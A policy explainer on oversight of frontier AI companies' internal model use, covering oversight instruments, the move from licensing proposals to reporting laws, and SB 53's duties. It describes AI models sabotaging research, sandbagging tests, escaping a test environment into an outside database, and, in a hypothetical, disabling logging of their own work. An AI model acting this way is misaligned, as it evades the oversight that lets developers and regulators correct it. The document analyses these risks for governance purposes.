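# Why reporting rather than approval became the compromise on internal use of frontier AI

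## Internal use of AI models and the ways governments can oversee it

Internal use of an AI model is use by the company that trained it, for the company's own work, whether or not outsiders ever get access. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among them), usually give a new model to their staff weeks or months before customers see it. By 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had adopted rules that touch on internal use. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may apply even to models that a company never releases. The rules in all four jurisdictions rely mainly on reporting: developers publish safety plans, file risk summaries and report incidents. None of the three US state laws requires developers to get permission before their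 staff use a model.

Most of that work is mundane. Models write the company's software: in May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They run experiments, generate training data and help evaluate other models. OpenAI's researchers have used Codex, the company's coding model, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, an example that Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) give in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

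Staff also work with versions that the public never gets. A "helpful-only" model complies with every request, including harmful ones, because it lacks the training that makes a released model refuse. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with such models as ordinary industry practice. They are useful because testers learn little about what a model could do when it refuses to answer. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in a trial that measured how much it helped people with virology protocols.

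The head start that staff get varies a lot. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had from 24 February 2026 and the public heard of on 7 April. Some future models may never be released to the public. People familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI described a debate over keeping frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, a summary of an Axios report of November 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

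Researchers disagree about what counts as internal use. For example, a company might sell a coding model to the public and also use it to write its own training code. Stix and colleagues would exclude this model because they count only systems available exclusively to the developing organisation. Delaney and colleagues would include it if the internal copy has greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than the public one. Charnock and colleagues define the term by task, and include any model that does work such as AI research, model evaluation or the upkeep of core infrastructure. The broad definition suits questions of oversight better, because the damage a model can do inside a company depends on what it can access there, whether or not a version is also sold to the public.

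### How internal use can harm outsiders

The usual tolerance for in-house testing fits AI badly because a locked building can contain a prototype car much better than it can contain software with a network connection. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the risk to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers. Harm can reach outsiders by three routes.

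An insider can misuse the model or steal it. An employee with a helpful-only version, which customers cannot buy, could use it to plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If an employee copies the weights, the files of numbers that make up the model, the developer loses control of that copy, and whoever receives it can remove the remaining safeguards.

The model can also act against its instructions. It might sabotage research, hide its abilities during tests or copy itself to outside servers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

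Automated AI research, the use of models to develop later models, is the slowest route and the hardest to see. If it speeds up progress, a company's capabilities can become far more advanced than the public or any government knows. Delaney and colleagues add that a developer may hold back its best research models to avoid helping competitors, which would widen the gap. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported early signs of AI accelerating its own development.

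Safety tests just before release come too late to prevent many of the harms that can arise during development and internal use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made this argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), pointing to theft, misuse by staff and models that misbehave during training.

### The instruments of oversight

Seven instruments recur in laws and proposals. The order below runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

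| Instrument | Who must act, and when | What a worried authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer sends a short notice when a model exists, crosses a threshold or enters use | Ask for more information |
| Risk summary | The developer files its own assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, at fixed intervals | Ask questions and alert other officials |
| Published safety framework | The developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks, then follows that plan | Seek penalties if the developer breaks its own plan |
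| Minimum standard | An authority or other outside body sets a required level of safety practice; the developer meets it from a set date | Seek penalties for falling short, whatever the developer's plan promised |
| Outside audit | An independent assessor checks the developer, often once a year | Use the findings to support its other powers |
| Stop power | The authority intervenes once an activity is under way | Order a halt or limits, or ask a court to do so |
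| Approval | The developer applies before it starts, and waits | Withhold permission |

Notifications, risk summaries and published frameworks provide information but leave decisions to the developer. California chose this approach deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the state's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safeguards and disclosing the evidence behind them while government bodies check the claims.

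Large developers must register through New York's portal by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. This comes close to a notification requirement, but the register lists companies, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that it does not show which systems those companies run internally.

A framework requires more of a developer. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a developer in California must explain in its framework, before using a model extensively inside the company, which assessments and safeguards it has in place and why it thinks they are adequate. The company still writes the framework itself. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, told Transformer that nothing in the state laws requires the practices to reach any minimum quality. A minimum standard would close that gap. *Responsible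 Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the federal government set binding safety standards for each developer's framework.

An audit's usefulness depends on the standard the auditor applies. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own safety plan. A company with a poor plan can therefore pass, even if the plan would fail an audit against a minimum standard.

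In the United States, government powers to stop or approve AI models exist mostly as proposals. Bills in Congress include evaluations before deployment and mechanisms to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law when Tam reviewed them in November 2026 in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model's release or use, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

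Approval of internal use is rarer still. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would forbid developers to deploy a model without complying with a federal evaluation programme. But the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so Kwon and Casper find that the ban would not apply to a model used only internally. They contrast this with medicine, where drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

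### An invented model, from training to wide use

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model called Larch, in a country where a legislature could pick any of the seven instruments.

On the day training ends, Larch is a set of files on the company's servers. If the notification law has a threshold based on training compute, the company sends the authority a one-page notice that Larch exists. The company's safety framework is already on its website and lists the tests a new model must undergo. A minimum standard, for instance on how well the company must guard the files, could apply immediately. No risk summary is due yet, and auditors have no reason to visit. An authority with the power to stop the company could in principle use it, but the one-page notice is all the information it has about Larch.

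Over the next two weeks, thirty employees test Larch, including a helpful-only version, on hacking and biology tasks. Under the framework, the company must run the tests it promised, and a minimum standard would set how demanding they must be. Approval is harder to apply here because the authority needs test results before it can judge an application, but testing is itself internal use, with some of the safeguards off. An approval law therefore has to allow some testing before approval and define where testing ends.

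In week three, 200 researchers want to use Larch to write code and run experiments. If approval is required, the company applies and the researchers keep using the older model until it gets an answer. Under the other instruments, they can start on Monday, provided the company meets any standard in force. A notification law tied to use would require the company to file its notice at this point. Delaney and colleagues would ask for much more than a notice, namely a report that argues, with evidence, why the model is safe enough to use internally.

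By week eight the whole staff has Larch, though nobody set a date for this. It works for hours unattended and has permission to change the code that will train its successor. Kwon and Casper stress that a model can go from experiment to daily reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment, while further training and new tools keep changing it. A quarterly risk summary may not arrive until week thirteen, after more than a month of wide use. Delaney and colleagues propose a faster schedule, with an update within 14 days once the earlier safety argument no longer holds. A yearly auditor might come months later and use the records to work out whether the company followed its framework. The approval authority has to decide whether the permission from week three covers Larch's new access to the training code.

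The summary then shows that Larch twice switched off the logging of its own work. An authority with only reporting powers can ask questions and alert other officials. California is in roughly this position. Transformer reported that a single science adviser reviews the filings and that even the governor cannot legally compel a company to act on them. If a minimum standard requires continuous logs, the authority can seek a penalty. With a stop power, it can order the company to remove Larch's access to the training code, or ask a judge to order it. An approval authority can refuse to extend the permission, but it can withdraw the existing permission only if the law also provides for that.

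### Public and confidential reports

Larch's risk summary could go on a public website or only to a regulator. Outside researchers can check a public report against other evidence, and customers or journalists can put pressure on the company even where the regulator has no power to. But Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing details of internal use could alert competitors to a new training run well before release, and that news of a big shift towards internal research could push rivals to speed up their own. A description of how the company vets staff and watches for theft would also help a thief. Delaney and colleagues would put that material in a confidential annex, and they suggest that developers deciding what to redact also consider that a misbehaving model might read the published version.

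Both groups end up with a similar split, in which the public gets a summary or redacted version and regulators or trusted third parties get the sensitive detail. That seems sensible, but it makes the regulator's capacity matter far more, because nobody else can catch a mistake in the confidential part. A regulator without the expertise to check that part has to take the developer's word for it.

### Approval and the power to halt

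Approval and a stop power can both end with Larch switched off, but approval keeps it idle until the authority acts, while a stop power lets it keep working until then. A stop power also usually shifts the burden of making a case from the developer, which would otherwise have to show that the use is safe enough, to the authority, which has to show that it is too dangerous. The authority's burden can be heavy. Under Anthropic's draft, Baker Botts reports, the government would have to point to a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

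Approval needs a starting point, which internal use often lacks. A government can use a stop power at any point, but only if somebody notices the problem in time, so the power depends on reports, audits and whistleblowers. Halting internal use ends the risks that come from that use, as METR noted, but the trained model is still on the company's servers, where someone can steal it.

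## How licensing proposals gave way to reporting laws, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, president of the research institute RAND, told a US Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the country needed a licensing regime for advanced AI, and that the most capable models should meet security guarantees before deployment. A month later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that licensed any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences. By the summer of 2026 three states had passed laws on frontier models, none of which required a licence.

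Between the licensing proposals and the reporting laws, California's legislature in 2024 and New York's in 2025 passed bills that let developers proceed without permission but forbade them to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk, though neither ban took effect.

| Text | What it provided for a model that is too dangerous | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | An oversight body could withhold the developer's licence | Never became law |
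| Federal executive order, October 2023 | No limit; the developer reported training plans and test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | The developer could not use or release it | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | The developer could not deploy it | Amendments removed the ban before it took effect |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | No limit beyond the developer's own framework | In force since January 2026 |
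| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | No limit beyond the developer's own framework | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | No limit beyond the developer's own framework, which auditors check from 2028 | Signed |

### Licensing in Washington

Altman's proposal got furthest with Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who ran the subcommittee he had addressed. In September 2023 they published a short framework for a US AI law. Under the text from Blumenthal's office, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants.

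The framework did not mention internal use. It required a licence to develop models, so it would presumably have applied to a company that never sold one. But the senators did not say whether a company needed new permission for each model before its staff could use it, which is the most important question for internal use.

Licensing never had unanimous support, even at Altman's hearing. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Congress did not enact the framework.

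President Biden's executive order of October 2023 instead used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, to require developers to tell the Department of Commerce about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to report their training plans, the results of safety tests, who held the model's weights and how those weights were protected. The duty began with training, so it covered models that the public might never see. A president could impose this kind of reporting without Congress, whereas a general licensing regime would almost certainly have needed a new statute. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the federal reporting duty.

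### What SB 1047 demanded

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It set a minimum standard, with outside audits and a role for the courts, but it was not a licensing bill, because companies would not have needed an official's approval before training, using or releasing a model.

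According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm before training a model. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before deployment, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm, keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards but would not have ruled on individual models.

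The committee says the bill also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, while the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) describes a ban on "releasing or using" one. The bill that the legislature sent to the governor supports the wider reading. It barred developers from using such a model for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. Under SB 1047, the thirty employees could still have tested the invented model Larch, but giving it to 200 researchers to write code would have been illegal if the risk was unreasonable.

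The developer would have made that judgement first, and the state could have disputed it afterwards. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. The attorney general could also have asked a judge for an injunction ordering the developer to stop.

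Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which the committee quotes, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions, regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for guardrails with enforceable consequences, which left room for a binding safety standard.

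### The California Report and SB 53

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, to supply the missing analysis. Their working group published a draft of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in March 2025 and the final version in June. The report cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer, to argue that AI companies should have to share what they know about their models.

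The report warned that capable systems might learn to deceive their developers and get around oversight, so oversight had to cover internal testing as well as what reaches the public. It also did not regard disclosure as enough. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, quotes the report's argument that third-party assessment is essential because developers alone cannot fully understand the technology's risks.

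Wiener already had a bill under way, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. On 8 July 2025, three weeks after the final report, he added disclosure requirements for large developers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged him to do so.

SB 53 replaced SB 1047's mandates with disclosure requirements. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, while the July version of SB 53, after the committee's changes, only required them to disclose whether they could. Developers also had to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risk, but the bill set no standard for their answers.

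### How the internal-use reports became confidential

The July version included one strong provision on internal use. Large developers would have had to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models, on a schedule each set for itself. They could redact trade secrets and security details if they described and justified the redactions. Bennett said publication would help decision-makers, experts and the public prepare for risks that emerge before a model's release. On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee widened the duty to cover assessments of dangerous capabilities.

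The publication requirement stayed in the bill until late summer. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis*, dated 26 August 2025, still lists it in an outline of the bill. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* records two further rounds of amendments, on 2 and 5 September. After the second, developers had to send only a confidential summary of each assessment to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The 2 September version still sent incident reports to the attorney general, so the 5 September amendments, made about a week before the legislature voted, probably introduced confidential reporting to the emergency office.

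Wiener announced the change at a hearing on 11 September, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Asked whether the bill would stifle innovation, he cited confidential filing and the right to redact trade secrets as protections for companies. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders.

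It is harder to establish who objected to publication. The committee's September analysis lists the change among those made "to address opposition concerns", and Transformer attributes it to fierce opposition from companies, but neither identifies a company that fought this provision. The trade associations' letters from July are only partial evidence, because they criticized other parts of the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that publishing so much detail in the reports on released models would deprive developers of their competitive edge and help malicious actors. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. Both arguments apply just as well to reports on internal use.

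The associations did address internal use once the reports became confidential. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, wrote jointly that filing every three months was unnecessary. They also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the files unless the emergency office protected them properly.

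Companies gained a good deal from the exchange. Developers had to submit only a summary, whereas the July text had required the assessment itself. Competitors and journalists would not see the assessments. The summaries would be exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need could read them. The state's annual public report would cover safety incidents but not the summaries.

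Safety advocates kept a legal duty to report on internal use, backed by penalties of up to $1 million for failing to file. They also gained a default reporting interval of three months, although a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. The public frameworks must still cover internal use. Developers could be more candid in a confidential filing to the state than on a redacted web page, but a duty to send a summary does not guarantee that.

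Bennett prepared the committee's analyses in both July and September, and the second claimed less for the bill. In July he wrote that it would give "insight and scrutiny" into models from training onwards. In September he wrote "some insight and scrutiny" and dropped the passage about helping the public prepare.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature went further than California's in 2025. The RAISE Act, which both houses passed in June, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined deployment as using a model or offering it to others, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. The ban would therefore have covered much everyday internal use.

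The amended law has no such ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and in 2026 lawmakers replaced much of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul said the law built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind.

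Illinois followed with SB 315, signed by July 2026. Its audits resemble a provision that California added in July 2025 and dropped that September. Starting in 2030, that provision would have had outside auditors check whether a developer followed its own safety plan. By the time Illinois acted, a state could add outside checks to California's design, but none of the three states had restored a ban on using a model that was too dangerous.

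### What lawmakers and officials accepted

Wiener's position changed the most. In 2024 he asked for a binding standard of care and a ban on unreasonable risks, and a year later he described SB 53 as a light-touch bill about transparency. He told the September hearing that the large companies had already promised to take safety steps, and that under the bill they would be asked to be open about whether they had protocols. He also argued that modest regulation protects innovation, because a disaster in an unregulated industry would provoke a much harsher response.

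Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had wanted more verification. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that her committee approved the July version 9–0 after adding the audits. The committee's analysis compared letting companies check themselves to letting students grade their own exams. When the bill came back in September without the audits, she still supported it, and the committee passed it 12–1. She emphasized the whistleblower protections, since people inside the companies could warn the state about dangers that bad actors would never disclose voluntarily.

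Newsom, who had demanded enforceable guardrails in his veto message, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. He said the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive.

### What developers accepted

OpenAI's position changed more than any other developer's. Altman suggested a licensing agency in 2023. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle frontier AI safety and that the bill could drive talent out of California. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmonisation with federal rules. The company consistently favoured federal over state authority, but it reversed its position on requiring approval.

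Anthropic's position had to change less because it had not campaigned for licensing. In 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047 that would have limited enforcement before any harm occurred, and after some of those changes it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 outright. In its letter to the committee, it favoured disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill and said the requirements would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed. It added that competition might otherwise push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The letter shows that an established developer could easily accept reporting because the law would mostly require it and its rivals to continue their existing practices.

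Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047. At the September hearing on SB 53, the committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had not taken a position, and Wiener said he could not speak for them. Their trade associations thanked him for his amendments but still objected to the bill.

### What safety advocates accepted

Several advocacy groups had asked for much more than reporting. The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. The Center for AI Policy published model federal legislation in 2024 that would have required permits for the riskiest systems. The committee's list of SB 53's supporters includes both groups. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 and then SB 53.

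In explaining why they backed the weaker bill, the sponsors focused on what it would add to voluntary promises. Billen called it the first legislation to hold companies to their existing commitments on safety testing and transparency. The Secure AI Project, another sponsor, wrote that SB 53 put the California Report's recommendations into law and would gather more evidence about risks such as AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. The group also counted it in the bill's favour that the demands on large companies were minimal compared with what they already did voluntarily. Its co-founder Thomas Woodside was criticising the lack of a minimum standard by July 2026, but the bill already lacked one when the group sponsored it, so the sponsors probably always saw it as a first step.

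The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, gave the fullest account of why an advocate might welcome transparency and still distrust it. In comments on the draft California Report, it argued that voluntary commitments were unstable because companies' incentives change, citing reports that Google had broken a 2023 promise to publish safety information with major releases. Legal duties would be harder to abandon. But CDT also warned of "transparency-washing", in which token disclosures place no burden on developers and use up the political will for stronger measures. It asked the working group to encourage outside assessments before deployment, and to consider reports at regular intervals as well as at each major release. SB 53's quarterly summaries resemble the regular reports CDT suggested, although CDT had wanted enough scientific detail for independent experts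 to check the work.

### Who never accepted the compromise

Some opponents thought even reporting went too far. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed SB 53 in September 2025, after the summaries became confidential. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless Wiener changed it further. These three groups accepted some form of disclosure in principle but disputed its detail, timing and penalties.

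Other groups thought reporting was far too weak. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction, and PauseAI, a protest movement, both want governments to halt frontier development. Neither is listed as a registered supporter or opponent of SB 53. The Future of Life Institute backed the bill but also wanted stricter limits. A month after Newsom signed it, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

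Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted more than reporting. In the same week that Newsom signed SB 53, they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill that ties deployment to federal evaluation. So the compromise was mainly a state one. The sponsors of California's bills, some frontier developers and two governors agreed on it, while the senators most associated with licensing kept seeking a federal check before deployment.

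### Why reporting won

The governors of California and New York made the decisive changes. Legislators in both states had voted to ban the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed California's bill, and Hochul signed New York's only with amendments that removed the ban. At least for this stage between licensing and reporting, the outcome therefore has to be explained by what the governors would sign rather than by what legislators would accept.

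The official explanation is lack of evidence, and the documents partly support it. Newsom asked for empirical analysis in his veto message, his working group recommended ways to produce more evidence, and Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law in the same terms, as a way to avoid both regulating too early and acting too late. But Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models, and so does SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, as the business groups pointed out in their letters. The largest difference between the bill Newsom vetoed and the one he signed was that SB 53 no longer limited what developers could do.

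The need for evidence also cannot explain the late amendments. Publishing the internal-use assessments would have let outside researchers study them, and independent audits would have tested the companies' claims. The final bill required neither, although the California Report had argued for third-party assessment.

Industry opposition is the best-documented cause of those amendments. The committee explicitly attributed the narrowing of the bill to opposition concerns, and Billen confirmed that the governor's office took part in the talks. Nobody involved has published an account of the negotiations, so we still don't know how much each company pressed for confidentiality. The idea that lobbying also decided the SB 1047 veto is an inference. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed that bill and got the result they wanted, but Newsom gave other reasons for the veto.

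A shortage of state expertise probably made reporting more attractive, though no governor cited it as the reason for rejecting a ban. The business groups objected in July 2025 to letting officials without subject-matter knowledge make rules, and the final bill took that power from the attorney general. California's Department of Justice expected to need only eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries to run an earlier version of SB 53. A team like that could receive reports but could hardly judge whether a frontier model was safe to use. The state's lack of expertise was partly a result of choosing a reporting law, however, since SB 1047 would have created a specialist board. People who commented on the draft California Report also questioned whether there were enough qualified auditors outside government.

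The order of events strongly suggests that advocates took what could pass. The same groups sponsored a bill with binding limits, saw it vetoed, and returned within a year with SB 53, which was built around a report the governor had commissioned. In public they said that SB 53 implemented expert advice and gave legal force to voluntary promises. Those reasons may well be sincere, but the veto, unlike them, explains why groups that had wanted pauses, permits or a ban would stop at disclosure.

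Fear of federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state law, has the weakest support in California as an explanation for the compromise. The US Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and Wiener expanded SB 53 a week later, just after the threat had receded. He told the September hearing that he would prefer a single federal regulation but did not expect one soon, because Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law. However, SB 53 let the emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, which shows that its drafters were planning for federal action.

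The timing fits better in New York. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act less than two weeks later. Matching California's law would weaken the complaint that states were creating conflicting rules. Hochul did speak of a common benchmark, but as a response to federal inaction, and she did not say she had dropped the ban to avoid a fight with the federal government.

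## What the reporting laws require for internal use

New York and Illinois copied most of the wording of California's SB 53, including nearly all the definitions, so SB 53 contains most of what the three states require of a company that uses its own models. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, requires a published safety framework, confidential risk summaries and incident reports, and it protects some employees who warn the authorities.

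### Who California covers, and for which risks

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a general-purpose model on which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company that keeps improving an old model can cross the threshold without starting a new one. A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

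Only large developers have to publish a framework or file risk summaries. Smaller ones must still report incidents, but the section on fines covers only large developers, so a smaller company that didn't report an incident would apparently face no penalty under this law.

The main duties all depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The statute defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

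- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition clearly covers internal use, because it includes risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it. It covers an employee who designs a pathogen with a helpful-only model, and a model that escapes from a company's servers. It does not list automated AI research, so a company whose models had doubled the speed of its own research would not have to report this unless it also foresaw a single incident of one of the listed kinds.

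SB 53 also requires a transparency report for each new model that a developer deploys. But the statute defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the requirement. Outsiders can read how a company manages internal use in general without knowing that a particular model exists.

### What the framework must say about internal use

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, three of which concern internal use. The company must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

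The review is the closest California comes to a checkpoint before internal use, but the company conducts it itself, and the statute does not define "extensively". For Larch, the hypothetical model, use by thirty testers probably isn't extensive, while use by the whole staff in week eight surely is. Use by the 200 researchers who want the model in week three is harder to classify. A careful developer could promise to finish its review before anyone outside the testing team gets access. Another could decide that only company-wide use is extensive, in which case Larch would write code for five weeks before any review.

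A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and breaking it is a violation even if no harm follows. This makes the law stronger than a pure disclosure rule, but it also gives companies a reason to make only modest or vague commitments, which are harder to break.

A developer can also change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. After any material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law therefore allows a company to relax its rule on internal use, start using a model under the new rule, and tell the public up to a month later, though having to justify the change publicly may discourage this.

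### The risk summary

Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use. They file every three months unless they tell the office in writing that they have chosen another reasonable schedule. The schedule does not have to be tied to events, so the start of a new model's wide use does not by itself make a summary due.

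This provision of the statute requires the developer to summarize any assessment that exists, but does not require it to carry one out. The framework determines how often and how thoroughly the developer assesses its models. The statute does not list what a summary must contain, and it does not require the developer to name the model, count its users or attach test results.

Developers file through a secure portal. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers and the public can use it to report incidents, and developers can also use it to submit the periodic summaries. The legislature justified keeping the summaries confidential with a finding that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

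The office can do little with a summary once it has one. SB 53 lets the office and the attorney general forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list internal-use summaries. The office must review the incident reports that developers submit, but the law does not require it to review the summaries or give it the power to demand the full assessment behind one. A worried official could perhaps still share a summary with a colleague elsewhere in government who needed to know, since the law does not expressly forbid it, but would lack the clear authority that exists for incident reports.

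### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states use the same definition. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

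Only the deception category applies before anyone has suffered harm. The theft of a model's weights would not be reportable if the thief had not yet used them. Nor would a model's escape be reportable if it hurt nobody, unless the model had deceived its developer in the process. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the late concessions to the bill's opponents included narrowing some categories to events that cause actual harm.

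Larch twice switched off the logging of its work. For this to be reportable under the deception category, its developer would have to decide that it was deceptive, not just a clumsy way to save disk space, and that it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Otherwise the developer would file nothing. The company therefore makes the first judgement about the most worrying kind of internal incident, and it also holds most of the evidence.

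A California developer must report a qualifying incident to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The office uses these reports to compile an anonymised, aggregated account for the legislature, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

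### Whistleblowers and fines

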